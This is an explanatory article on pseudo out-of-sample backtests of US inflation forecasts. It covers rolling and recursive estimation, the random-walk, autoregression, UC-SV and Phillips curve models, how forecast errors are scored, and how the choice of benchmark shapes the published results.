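# Testing inflation forecasts out of sample: rolling backtests, fair comparisons and the limits of short data

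## How an out-of-sample forecast test works

An out-of-sample forecast test measures a forecasting model's errors on data that weren't used to build it. Economists have often used such tests on forecasts of inflation, the rate at which a price index rises, because central banks care about where prices will be one or two years ahead. Usually, an economist picks a past date, estimates the model using only data up to that date, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. The economist then moves the date forward one quarter and repeats the process. Economists call this a pseudo out-of-sample test, or *backtest*.

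Quarterly inflation is the growth of a price index over three months, expressed as an annual rate. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, write it as $\pi_t = 400\ln(P_t/P_{t-1})$, so an index that rises from 100 to 100.5 in a quarter gives inflation of about 2 percent. Four-quarter inflation, $\pi^4_t = 100\ln(P_t/P_{t-4})$, is the average of the last four quarterly rates. American studies use several indexes: the consumer price index (CPI), the deflator for personal consumption expenditure (PCE), the GDP deflator, which covers everything the economy produces, and "core" versions that leave out food and energy.

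### Why a good fit does not ensure good forecasts

Most of these models are linear regressions, in which the forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of predictors. Estimation sets the weights (the coefficients) to minimize the sum of squared errors over past data. Adding a column of random numbers to the regression will therefore improve its fit to the past or leave it unchanged, because the new weight could always be set to zero. This guarantee doesn't extend to later quarters, where any weight on the random numbers adds noise to every forecast.

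Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe a researcher who tries ten predictors and keeps the one with the most explanatory power. That predictor may have won by luck in that particular sample. A backtest on later data is one way to find out, provided the researcher does not then try several backtests and keep the best result.

The relationship between inflation and its predictors also changes over time. Clark and McCracken (2003), in *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation*, studied the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and an estimate of what it could sustainably produce. In regressions on US data from 1957 to 2001, the gap had a highly significant coefficient, but it did not consistently improve forecasts. For the GDP deflator four quarters ahead, adding one common version of the gap to a model that used only past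 inflation cut the typical forecast error by about 10 percent in 1977–84 and by 16 percent in 1985–92, but raised it by 7 percent in 1993–2001. Based on simulations, Clark and McCracken attributed most of the mismatch between fit and forecasts to shifts in the gap's coefficient.

If the relationship is stable and the only question is whether a coefficient differs from zero, a conventional test on the full sample will often detect a difference more reliably than a backtest, as Clark and McCracken concede in their 2011 survey, because it uses all the data at once. The least controversial reason to run a backtest is that somebody intends to forecast with the model.

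### One backtest, step by step

An example test uses 200 quarters (fifty years) of data on inflation and unemployment. Each forecast uses 40 quarters of data, the *estimation window*, to predict average inflation over the next four quarters, the *forecast horizon*.

1. Stand at the end of quarter 40 and estimate the regression on quarters 1 to 40. The regression needs pairs: conditions at some date, and inflation over the four quarters that followed. The latest complete pair joins unemployment in quarter 36 to inflation over quarters 37–40, so 40 quarters of data yield at most 36 pairs.
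2. Put the values for quarter 40 into the estimated equation. The result is a forecast of inflation over quarters 41–44.
3. Subtract the forecast from actual inflation over those quarters and store the error.
4. Drop quarter 1, add quarter 41, estimate again, and forecast quarters 42–45.
5. Carry on to quarter 196. Its forecast covers quarters 197–200, the last span with a known outcome.

The starting points run from quarter 40 to quarter 196, which makes 157 forecasts. In general, according to Clark and McCracken's 2011 survey, the number of forecasts equals the number of quarters after the first window, minus the horizon, plus one. Here, that is 160 − 4 + 1. These forecasts are the *evaluation sample*, and economists write its size as *P*.

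The sample of forecasts is much smaller than it looks because the periods they cover overlap. Four-quarter forecasts made in quarters 40 and 41 have three target quarters in common. If a jump in oil prices unexpectedly raises inflation in quarter 44, it affects the errors of the forecasts made in quarters 40, 41, 42 and 43. Even a four-quarter forecast that uses all available information therefore has errors that are correlated with those of forecasts made up to three quarters earlier or later. The 160 target quarters contain only 40 four-quarter forecasts that do not overlap. At a horizon of eight quarters, the same data give 153 forecasts, of which only 20 do not overlap. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, warn that their eight-quarter comparisons carry considerable sampling uncertainty because they have so few non-overlapping periods.

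Actual studies often have less data. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) uses 169 quarters of core PCE inflation, from the start of 1983 to the start of 2025, and leaves out earlier years because the way statisticians calculated the index changed. A 40-quarter window and a four-quarter horizon would leave 126 forecasts, 32 of them without overlap.

A backtest must keep later information out of every step, and leaks are easy to miss. If the economist uses the whole fifty years of data to choose how many past quarters go into the regression, the forecast from quarter 40 depends partly on data from quarter 200. Trend estimates can also leak later information. An "unemployment gap" measures unemployment against its own slow-moving trend, and the smoothest estimates of that trend average over quarters before and after each date. Stock and Watson (2007) use these two-sided gaps to describe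 history, but they predict with one-sided gaps, which replace the unknown future values with forecasts. Most backtests also have a subtler leak, because they use today's revised statistics instead of the numbers that forecasters had at the time.

### Rolling and recursive estimation

The procedure above is *rolling* estimation, in which the window drops an old quarter each time it adds a new one and so keeps its length. In *recursive* estimation, the window keeps its starting point and grows, so the forecast from quarter 196 would use all 196 quarters. Stock and Watson use both in their 2008 study, with a ten-year rolling window and a recursive window that starts in 1953 or at the first quarter for which a series exists. A *fixed* scheme estimates the coefficients only once, before the first forecast.

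The choice between rolling and recursive estimation depends on how stable the economy is. A recursive window uses more data and so estimates the coefficients more precisely, which is an advantage as long as the old data follow the same relationship as the new. If they do not, the recursive estimates still include the outdated data. A rolling window drops old data, but a ten-year window takes ten years to drop everything from before a change. The behaviour of US inflation was changing fast in the late 1980s, and Stock and Watson found in 2007 that one of their rolling models performed worse relative to a simpler forecast in those years, while its estimates caught up. A compromise is to keep the old data but give them less weight. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* weights its data with a half-life of ten years, so a quarter ten years ago counts half as much as the current one.

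The forecaster also has to choose the length of the window and the date of the first forecast. Hall, Tavlas and colleagues found in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows* that windows of varying length offer little advantage over a fixed length as long as inflation does not switch between stationary behaviour (a tendency to return to a stable average) and non-stationary behaviour. A later first forecast means better estimates behind each forecast but fewer forecasts to judge by.

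### Direct and iterated forecasts

The regression in the example makes a *direct* forecast, because it links today's conditions to inflation over the whole of the next year. An *iterated* forecast uses a model that predicts one quarter ahead and runs it repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. This is easy when the model contains only past inflation, but a model that includes unemployment also needs forecasts of future unemployment, which require another model. For example, the economist Robert Gordon's "triangle" model, which explains inflation by past inflation, unemployment and supply shocks such as import prices, needs separate equations for unemployment, food and energy prices, and import prices to forecast a year ahead.

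In theory, the iterated forecast uses the data better if the one-quarter model is right, and the direct forecast is less affected if that model is wrong. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested both on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. The iterated forecasts were typically more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon. For inflation alone, Stock and Watson's 2007 study found only a small difference. The two versions of the same model performed within about 7 percent of each other, and neither was clearly better.

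### The models that recur

A forecast error means little by itself, so economists compare each model's errors with those of a *benchmark*, a simple forecast that a more elaborate model should beat. Three benchmarks for inflation use only past inflation.

The **autoregression** (AR) predicts a series from its own past. In Stock and Watson's version the regression is

$$\pi^h_{t+h} - \pi_t = \mu + \alpha_1\Delta\pi_t + \alpha_2\Delta\pi_{t-1} + \dots + \text{error},$$

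where $h$ is the horizon and $\Delta\pi_t$ is the change in inflation since the previous quarter. In words: the gap between average inflation over the next $h$ quarters and inflation now equals a constant plus a weighted sum of recent changes. A standard criterion, which rewards fit and charges for every extra coefficient, picks between one and six past changes, and does so afresh at each date. Because the equation works in changes, the forecast starts from today's level and has no fixed average to return to. Other authors work in levels. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) has an AR(1), an autoregression with one past value, in which the forecast is a constant plus a multiple of current inflation; with a multiple below one, forecasts drift back towards a long-run average.

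The **random-walk forecast** has no coefficients to estimate. Inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four:

$$\pi^4_{t+4|t} = \pi^4_t,$$

where the subscript $t+4|t$ marks a forecast for date $t+4$ made at date $t$. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, made it famous as the forecast that unemployment-based models could not beat over the previous fifteen years. The name covers more than one forecast, though. In *Forecasting in the Fog* the random walk carries forward current inflation, and if current inflation is a single quarter's rate, the result is a good deal jumpier than a four-quarter average.

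Stock and Watson's **unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility** (UC-SV) splits each quarter's inflation into a lasting part and a passing part:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each quarter, the trend $\tau_t$ changes permanently by a random step $\varepsilon_t$, while the disturbance $\eta_t$ lasts only that quarter. Nobody observes the two parts separately, so a statistical filter estimates them from the inflation data, and the current estimate of the trend is the forecast for every horizon. "Stochastic volatility" means that the typical sizes of $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ also drift over time, at a speed controlled by one preset number.

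The drift determines how much the forecast should react to news. When trend steps are large, a jump in inflation will probably last, and the filter puts most of the weight on the latest quarter. When they are small, the jump is probably noise. If the sizes held constant, the forecast would be a weighted average of past inflation whose weights shrink by the same factor, $\theta$, with each quarter further back. Stock and Watson estimated in 2007 that $\theta$ was about 0.25 for 1970–83 and 0.65 for 1984–2004. The lower value puts 75 percent of the weight on the latest quarter and 19 percent on the one before. The higher value puts 35, 23, 15 and 10 percent on the last four quarters, fairly close to the random-walk forecast's 25 percent each. This helps explain much of why the random-walk forecast did well after 1984 and badly before.

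UC-SV is also an example of how hard it is to keep later data out of a backtest. Its preset number reflected the full data set, so the 2007 paper lists the UC-SV results under the heading "not pseudo out-of-sample".

The **Phillips curve regression** adds economic activity. Its idea is that inflation tends to fall when unemployment is high and to rise when it is low. The usual forecasting version takes the autoregression and puts in unemployment, $u_t$:

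$$\pi^h_{t+h} - \pi_t = \mu + \alpha_1\Delta\pi_t + \dots + \beta_1 u_t + \beta_2 u_{t-1} + \dots + \text{error}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\mu$ is 1.8, the only unemployment coefficient is −0.3, and inflation has lately been steady. At 6 percent unemployment the two terms cancel and the forecast is for no change in inflation. At 8 percent the forecast is for inflation 0.6 points lower. The unemployment rate at which the terms cancel is the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. Some versions let the NAIRU move. For example, *Forecasting in the Fog* measures unemployment against its own average over the previous 60 observations. Other versions replace unemployment with the output gap or the share of industrial capacity in use, and the term "Phillips curve forecast" now covers all of these.

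The model with unemployment reduces to the autoregression when all its unemployment coefficients are zero. Economists call two such models *nested* because the larger contains the smaller, and nesting makes it harder to compare their errors.

### Scoring the errors

The standard score is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. Its square root, the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), is in the same units as inflation, so an RMSE of 0.6 means that forecasts typically miss by about 0.6 percentage points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point.

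Comparing RMSEs from different periods is a poor way to judge models. In Stock and Watson's 2007 paper, the autoregression's RMSE for GDP inflation four quarters ahead was 1.89 points over 1970–83 and 0.62 over 1984–2004. The method was the same in both periods, but inflation was less volatile in the second. Researchers therefore use the *relative RMSE*, which is a model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's over the same quarters. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. Some papers, including Stock and Watson's, report relative MSEs instead. A relative MSE is the square of the relative RMSE, so it is further from 1. For example, a relative MSE of 1.48 is a relative RMSE of 1.22.

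The ratio is fair only if both sets of errors come from the same dates. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a monthly study of Canada, scores its six models at each horizon only on the dates that all six share. It has 57 evaluation dates at its shorter horizons and 45 at twelve months.

A small example, again with invented numbers, has two models and four quarters. For simplicity the forecasts do not overlap.

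| Quarter | Error of A | Error of B | A squared | B squared | A squared minus B squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.25 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The RMSEs are 0.97 for A and 0.91 for B, so B's relative RMSE with A as the benchmark is about 0.94. This 6 percent improvement, which many papers would present as a modest success, depends entirely on quarter 3. The *loss differential* in the last column sums to 0.45 over the four quarters, and quarter 3 alone contributes 1.04. B was worse in two of the other three quarters, and without quarter 3 its relative RMSE would be 1.18.

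The average favours B, but that result depends on one quarter in which both models missed badly and B missed by less. Formal tests of equal accuracy assess whether that is skill or luck by comparing the average loss differential with its variation from quarter to quarter. Stata's *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a tutorial from a maker of statistical software, gives a real example. It forecasts changes in US inflation one quarter ahead, recursively, from 2002 to 2016, with and without unemployment. Over 55 forecasts, including unemployment lowers the MSE from 0.921 to 0.904, a relative RMSE of 0.99. The average loss differential is 0.017, and its standard error is 0.051, three times as large.

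## Backtests on past data: does unemployment help forecast US inflation?

In the 1980s, unemployment seemed to help forecast US inflation. Unemployment jumped in 1980, inflation then fell steeply, and Phillips curve models forecast the fall. In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson report that Stockton and Glassman (1987) tested a version of Gordon's triangle model on 1977–84, and that its RMSE eight quarters ahead was 20 percent below an autoregression's. In the survey's own calculations, Phillips curve models were more accurate than an autoregression almost throughout 1965–90. The main exception came around 1986, when oil prices temporarily fell. The triangle model first missed the drop in inflation and then forecast that it would last longer than it did.

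### Unemployment against other indicators

Stock and Watson (1999), in *Forecasting Inflation*, tested inflation forecasts on monthly data from 1959 to 1997. They estimated each model recursively and, from January 1970, forecast inflation over the next twelve months. One model used unemployment, and others replaced it with a different indicator, such as housing starts, an interest rate or the money supply. In their 2008 survey, they put the number of indicators at 168, of which 85 measure economic activity. The working-paper version of the 1999 paper has 189 besides unemployment.

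They scored 1970–83 and 1984–96 separately. For the CPI, the unemployment forecast's RMSE was 0.89 times the autoregression's in the first period and 1.01 times in the second. For the PCE deflator, the ratios were 1.00 and 0.97. Unemployment therefore gave a large gain only for the CPI in 1970–83, and even that gain is uncertain. The autoregression's MSE in that case was 1.26 times the unemployment forecast's, with a standard error of 0.19, so the ratio is only about 1.4 standard errors above 1.

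Stock and Watson still came to a favourable conclusion about the Phillips curve, because they defined it broadly. Capacity utilization and manufacturing and trade sales each gave more accurate forecasts than unemployment for both price indexes in both periods, and an index that combined 61 activity measures did better still. Interest rates and commodity prices did not improve on unemployment, and money supply measures gave at best small and unreliable gains in accuracy. Purchasing managers' new orders were more accurate than unemployment before 1984 and less accurate afterwards, while the reverse was true of consumer expectations. Stock and Watson warned that with so many candidates, some of the best performers might do worse in later data.

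Their last forecast dates from September 1996. In a footnote, they observed that inflation had recently been below Phillips curve forecasts but judged the episode too recent to assess.

They also tried a forecast of no change in inflation, but its RMSE for the CPI in 1984–96 was 1.56 times that of the unemployment forecast. The paper measures changes from the latest month's annualized inflation rate, so "no change" appears to mean that this one month's rate continues for a year.

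### The random-walk forecast

Atkeson and Ohanian based their random-walk forecast on the past year's inflation instead of the latest month's, which averages out much of the noise. They compared this forecast over 1984–99 with a textbook Phillips curve, two models similar to Stock and Watson's, and forecasts by the Federal Reserve Board's staff.

*Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* (Lansing, 2002) describes the textbook model as a regression of the four-quarter change in inflation on a constant and the unemployment rate. Atkeson and Ohanian varied the price index (CPI, core CPI and PCE), the activity measure and the number of lags, which gave 264 specifications. According to Stock and Watson's survey, the RMSEs of these models ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of a random-walk forecast, so the best Phillips curve was only 1 percent more accurate and the worst had errors nearly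 twice as large. The models also predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

Stock and Watson write that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were less accurate than the random walk over 1984–99, while Lansing describes the two as essentially equal in accuracy over 1984–96. On either account, the staff did not improve on a forecast based only on last year's inflation, even though they could use judgement and far more data than a small regression.

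The changing slope of the Phillips curve explains a good part of this. Atkeson and Ohanian found that the slope was clearly negative over 1960–83 and close to zero afterwards. Lansing's estimates from successive 15-year windows range from −1.17 to +0.05. A model that still used data from the 1970s therefore kept forecasting large moves in inflation that did not happen. Forecasts were especially bad in the late 1990s, when unemployment fell to its lowest in 30 years and standard models repeatedly forecast too much inflation. Stock and Watson attribute these errors to fast productivity growth, which held prices down but did not yet show in the statistics of the time.

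The 1999 and 2001 results conflict less than they seem to. After 1984 the unemployment forecast was about as accurate as an autoregression, as Stock and Watson had found. The random-walk forecast was more accurate than the autoregression over 1984–99, and so more accurate than the unemployment forecast too. The broad activity index does not change this. Atkeson and Ohanian used a version of it, the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, as their second activity measure.

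The 264 specifications provide less evidence than their number suggests because they all forecast the same sixteen years. An unusual event in those years, such as the productivity surge, affects them all. The specifications show that the result does not depend on one price index or one choice of lags, but they are a poor guide to whether it would hold in other years.

### Other periods and other horizons

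Fisher, Liu and Zhou (2002), in *When Can We Forecast Inflation?*, estimated Phillips curves on rolling 15-year windows and found them more accurate than the random-walk forecast over 1977–84. Over 1985–2000 the random walk was more accurate, as Atkeson and Ohanian had found. Within that period, over 1993–2000, the random walk was more accurate for core CPI and the Phillips curve for core PCE.

The forecast horizon mattered too. In Lansing's account of their results, the Phillips curve was consistently more accurate than the random walk two years ahead. It also correctly predicted the direction of change in inflation 60 to 70 percent of the time. Fisher, Liu and Zhou suggested that Phillips curves forecast relatively poorly when inflation is stable and after a regime change (a lasting shift in how inflation behaves or how the central bank responds to it).

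Stock and Watson's 2007 paper found the same dependence when comparing forecasts that don't use unemployment. The random-walk forecast beat other forecasts based on past inflation only at the four-quarter horizon and in the years Atkeson and Ohanian studied, when it closely matched the UC-SV model's forecasts. Forecasts that used unemployment, output gaps or output growth did not systematically improve on the UC-SV model either.

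Later studies mostly agreed with Atkeson and Ohanian about the years after 1984. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) tried ten versions of the Phillips curve over 1985–2002 and 1995–2002, and none reliably improved on forecasts from past inflation, though surveys of forecasters did. Canova (2007) found the same for the United States over 1996–2000. But Gavin and Kliesen (2008), who used monthly data for 1983–2007, found that forecasts from estimated activity factors were 5 to 12 percent more accurate than both the autoregression and the random walk. In their data the autoregression was also more accurate than the random walk for three of four inflation series, the opposite of Atkeson and Ohanian's finding. Stock and Watson suspect that the cause is either the additional years or some subtle difference between monthly and quarterly data.

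Diron and Mojon (2008) found that an even simpler forecast, a constant 2 percent for core PCE inflation, was more accurate eight quarters ahead than the autoregression and the random walk over 1995–2007. But they chose 2 percent after seeing the data for that period, and the United States had no official inflation target at the time. A forecaster in 1995 would have had no particular reason to pick that number, so Stock and Watson do not count the result as a backtest.

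### Could the failure be noise?

The studies above mostly compare RMSEs, and an RMSE from a short period is uncertain. Clark and McCracken examined this uncertainty in 2006 with a bootstrap, in which researchers use an estimated model to generate many artificial histories, run the same backtest on each, and see how widely the results vary by chance. The method doesn't depend on formulas that are accurate only in very long samples.

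They applied it to forecasts of the GDP deflator and core CPI that used output gaps. They concluded that much of the Phillips curve's relatively poor performance could be a statistical artefact, and that a stable Phillips curve could have produced it. But they also found signs that the coefficients on the output gap had changed.

One reason for the uncertainty, given in Stock and Watson's survey, is that the years 1990–2003 contain only 14 four-quarter forecast errors that do not overlap. Suppose two models have equal true accuracy and their errors are independent and normally distributed. With 14 errors each, the ratio of their RMSEs would fall between about 0.58 and 1.73 in 95 percent of samples. Real forecasting models tend to miss in the same direction at the same time, which narrows the range considerably, but a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9 would still be weak evidence that one model is more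 accurate.

The Phillips curve's successes are just as uncertain. Fisher, Liu and Zhou's favourable results for 1977–84 and 1993–2000 come from eight years each, so there is little independent data to show that unemployment stopped helping forecasts in 1984 or began helping again in 1993. Estimates of the curve's slope, which use the same years in a different way, strengthen the evidence for a change around 1984.

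### Does unemployment help in a recession?

An average over many years could hide a model that helps only occasionally. Stock and Watson's 2008 comparison of 192 forecasting procedures suggested that Phillips curves did relatively well in some episodes and badly in others. They gave the example of a forecaster who learns that a recession will begin next quarter and that unemployment will jump by two percentage points. The formal evidence suggests that the forecaster should ignore this news, but Stock and Watson suspected that most would lower their inflation forecast anyway. They also noticed that Phillips curves had done better when unemployment was more than about 1.5 points away from its trend.

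In *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2017) forecast PCE inflation two, four, six and eight quarters ahead, from 1969 to 2014. They used rolling windows of 60 quarters and the data that forecasters had at the time. They compared the Phillips curve with a random-walk forecast and with a weighted average of past inflation, like the constant-size version of Stock and Watson's model, whose weights they re-estimated for each window. They tested whether the Phillips curve was more accurate on average, and whether its relative accuracy improved in recessions, when forecasters thought a recession likely, or when unemployment was far from trend.

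The weighted average of past inflation was more accurate on average than the Phillips curve, both over the whole period and after 1984. A version of the Phillips curve with a separate slope for large unemployment gaps did no better. The sample didn't contain enough variation to estimate the threshold for a large gap in each window, so the backtest used a fixed threshold of 1.2 points, based on data up to 2014. This gave the model an advantage, because that data wasn't all available at the time of the earlier forecasts.

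The Phillips curve's forecasts improved somewhat relative to the benchmarks when the economy was weak and tended to get worse when it was strong. The gains were fairly common against the random walk but rare against the weighted average. After 1984, no measure of the state of the economy significantly improved the Phillips curve relative to the weighted average. Dotsey and his co-authors answered no to Stock and Watson's question, and the journal version, Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018), has the same conclusions.

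Their estimates also show that in the mid-1970s, an unexpected one-point rise in inflation raised the long-run forecast by about 0.9 points. In the windows that ended around 2014, it had almost no effect on that forecast, because inflation now returned quickly to its average. The coefficient on unemployment shrank to near zero around 2000 and then turned positive. As a result, high unemployment after the 2008–09 recession raised the model's inflation forecast, which was too high.

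Unemployment may still affect inflation despite these results. Barnichon and Shapiro (2024), in *Phillips Meets Beveridge*, point out that a central bank works against the relationship the regression tries to measure. When a boom threatens to raise inflation, the bank raises interest rates. If it did this perfectly, inflation would stay at 2 percent while unemployment rose and fell, so unemployment would not help predict inflation even though it affected it. An indicator may also forecast well only because it moves with the true cause. A backtest can show whether adding unemployment would have reduced forecast errors in those years, but a central bank needs other evidence to estimate how much inflation would change if it pushed unemployment up.

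### The surge of 2021–23

Inflation was so stable before the pandemic that there was little for any model to predict. Barnichon and Shapiro forecast core PCE inflation a year ahead on ten-year rolling windows. They compared unemployment with about ten other measures of how stretched the economy was, each a candidate to replace it in the Phillips curve. Over 2005–19 the differences in accuracy between the measures were tiny. They became noticeable only after the pandemic, when all the forecasts got much worse, some more than others. Barnichon and Shapiro conclude that large movements in inflation are needed to tell the measures apart.

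The best measures were the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people and estimates of what it costs a firm to fill a vacancy. To check whether this held outside 2021–23, Barnichon and Shapiro extended the forecasts back to 1977 to include another period of high inflation. The vacancy measures were again more accurate than the unemployment rate, with an MSE about 30 percent lower and an RMSE roughly 16 percent lower. The vacancy–unemployment ratio also did better in 1929–40.

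This is good evidence that vacancies are a better measure than unemployment alone. It doesn't settle Atkeson and Ohanian's question, because Barnichon and Shapiro report every score relative to the unemployment forecast, not a random walk. Their main unemployment series also leaves out workers on temporary layoff, which removes the 2020 spike. The adjustment is sensible, but they made it after seeing the spike.

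*Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, another recent paper, treats the usual predictors as imperfect signs of a single unobserved price pressure. Its forecasts of core PCE inflation six to eight quarters ahead are more accurate than those of a traditional Phillips curve. The paper suggests that a model for normal times may need to leave 2021–23 out of its estimation data. Forecasters in 2021 would have found this hard to do, because nobody knew how long the inflation surge would last.

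*Forecasting in the Fog* (August 2026) includes the random walk. Its forecasts use recursive estimation, start in February 2007 and, at the longest horizon, run to June 2025. It measures inflation over twelve months, so at the twelve-month horizon its random walk is the monthly version of Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast. The table gives the RMSEs in percentage points.

| Horizon | Random walk | Autoregression | Phillips curve | Phillips curve relative to random walk | Phillips curve relative to autoregression |
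|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.809 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 1.292 | 1.377 | 1.400 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 12 months | 2.141 | 2.014 | 1.936 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The random walk is most accurate at the two shorter horizons, where overlap between periods makes forecasting easier. The twelve months to June and the twelve months to September share nine months, so a forecast made three months ahead already has data for most of the period it covers. At the twelve-month horizon the periods don't overlap, and the Phillips curve's errors are 10 percent smaller than the random walk's.

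More than half of that gain does not come from unemployment. The autoregression, which is the same model without the unemployment term, is already 6 percent more accurate than the random walk. Its forecasts drift back towards an average, which helped a lot when inflation fell after 2022. Adding unemployment reduces the error by another 4 percent at twelve months but slightly increases it at three and six months.

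The surge also strongly influences these figures. In June 2022 US consumer prices were about 9 percent higher than a year earlier. A year later the figure was about 3 percent, so a random-walk forecast from June 2022 missed by about 6 points. When errors are squared, that one miss counts as much as 36 one-point misses. The period from 2007 to 2025 contains about 18 twelve-month spans that do not overlap, and only a few of them fall in the surge.

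With so few independent observations, even a large difference in accuracy can be statistically inconclusive. The most accurate model in the study at twelve months was gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees. Its RMSE was 1.304, a third lower than the Phillips curve's. A standard test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.22, meaning two equally accurate methods would show a gap at least this large about 22% of the time.

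## Comparing models on the same data

Comparing RMSEs from different papers rarely shows which model forecasts better, because economists test their models on different data. Stock and Watson observe in their 2008 survey that papers on US inflation differ in sample period, inflation series and benchmark, and that the results are "curiously dependent upon these details".

In their calculations, the UC-SV model's four-quarter-ahead RMSE for the CPI was 2.35 points in 1977–84 and 0.68 in 1993–2000. In 2001–07, the same model's RMSE was 1.05 for the CPI and 0.53 for core CPI. A reader who saw the last two figures in separate papers could easily think they came from different models, one twice as accurate as the other. The estimation window can matter as much as the price index. In 1985–92, a forecast of core CPI inflation from unemployment had an RMSE 17 percent below UC-SV's with recursive estimation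 and 52 percent above it with a ten-year rolling window.

A relative RMSE adjusts for how hard a period is to forecast, because the benchmark is tested on the same quarters as the model. But the result also depends on how good the benchmark is.

### How the benchmark changes the result

The same forecasts can look better or worse depending on the benchmark. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 1.10 points. Compared with an autoregression whose RMSE over the same quarters is 1.375, it has a relative RMSE of 0.80, a 20 percent improvement. Compared with a stronger simple benchmark whose RMSE is 1.08, it has a relative RMSE of 1.02, which is slightly worse than the benchmark.

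The same thing happens with real forecasts. Stock and Watson give each model's RMSE relative to UC-SV, so dividing one model's ratio by another's gives the first model's RMSE with the second as the benchmark. The table shows the results for their recursive unemployment forecast of CPI inflation, four quarters ahead.

| Period | Relative to autoregression | Relative to random walk | Relative to UC-SV |
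|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 1977–84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 1985–92 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 2001–07 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.36 |

In 2001–07 the unemployment forecast's errors were 2 percent smaller than the autoregression's, but 19 percent larger than the random walk's and 36 percent larger than UC-SV's. No fixed correction would make papers with different benchmarks comparable, because the benchmarks' ranking changes from period to period. The autoregression was more accurate than the random walk in 1993–2000 but less accurate in 1985–92 and 2001–07.

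This explains some of the most impressive published results. Wright's *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging* (2003) averages forecasts from 93 regressions, each with past inflation and one other predictor. It uses either equal weights or Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to regressions better supported by past data. For the CPI four quarters ahead, over 1971–2003, equal weights reduced the MSE by 20 percent relative to an autoregression, and one version of the Bayesian weights reduced it by 25.5 percent. For core CPI over 1987–2003, the same Bayesian version more than halved the MSE, a reduction of about 30 percent in RMSE.

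Stock and Watson think these gains come more from a poor benchmark than from good forecasts. Wright's benchmark autoregression predicts inflation over the next year from a constant and inflation over the past year. He estimated it recursively on data that start in 1960, so its forecasts for the 1990s were probably pulled up towards an average that included the 1970s. The results for asset prices also suggest a weak benchmark. Averages based only on 23 interest-rate, share-price and commodity-price predictors roughly halved the MSE for core CPI over 1987–2003, although Stock and Watson's survey describes the record of interest-rate spreads, a main group among those predictors, as generally negative.

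Wright's main conclusion, that Bayesian weights beat equal weights, does not have this problem. He divided both MSEs by the same autoregression's MSE, so the benchmark cancels out when the two methods are compared.

Kilian and Inoue's *How Useful is Bagging in Forecasting Economic Time Series?* tested bagging, which fits a model to many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts. According to Stock and Watson, the comparison used 30 predictors to forecast CPI inflation twelve months ahead over 1983–2003. A forecast from a single factor, a weighted combination of the predictors, had an RMSE 20 percent below an autoregression's. Stock and Watson found this gain surprisingly large and attributed it to the choice of benchmark and the inclusion of 1983. The more elaborate methods had RMSEs between 0.97 and 1.14 times that of the single-factor forecast.

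Averages over many studies also depend on the benchmark. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, collected 45,111 relative RMSEs from 46 studies of models that summarize large data sets in a few factors. After they removed outliers, 19,819 ratios for inflation remained, with an average of 0.975. The average was 0.916 against random walks and 1.026 against autoregressions and closely related models, so the factor models were on average more accurate than the first kind of simple forecast but less accurate than the second. More than half of the ratios compared factor models with regressions on particular indicators, including Phillips curves, and these averaged 0.938.

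Part of the gap between benchmarks may come from differences between the studies, such as the country or years they cover. Eickmeier and Ziegler used a regression to separate these influences. The effect of using a random walk as the benchmark was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for correlation between results from the same study or data set. There is also less evidence than the number of ratios suggests, because 13 of the 46 studies used the same US data set or a slightly modified version of it.

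### 192 procedures on one data set

Stock and Watson dealt with this by rerunning everything themselves. They used quarterly US data from 1953 to the start of 2008 and forecast five inflation measures four quarters ahead: the CPI, the PCE deflator, the core versions of both, and the GDP deflator. They compared 157 models and 35 ways of combining forecasts, and divided every RMSE by the UC-SV model's. The scores cover six periods of six to nine years each. Each model needed at least 40 quarters of data before its first forecast, so models whose data start late have no scores for the early periods.

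The models include autoregressions with different rules for choosing the number of lags, versions of Gordon's triangle model, and regressions that each use one of 15 predictors, mostly measures of economic activity. Many predictors enter in more than one form, for example as a level, a change and a gap from trend. Most regressions have both a rolling and a recursive version. Stock and Watson knew that surveys of professional forecasters performed well, but left them out because they wanted to learn how to improve models.

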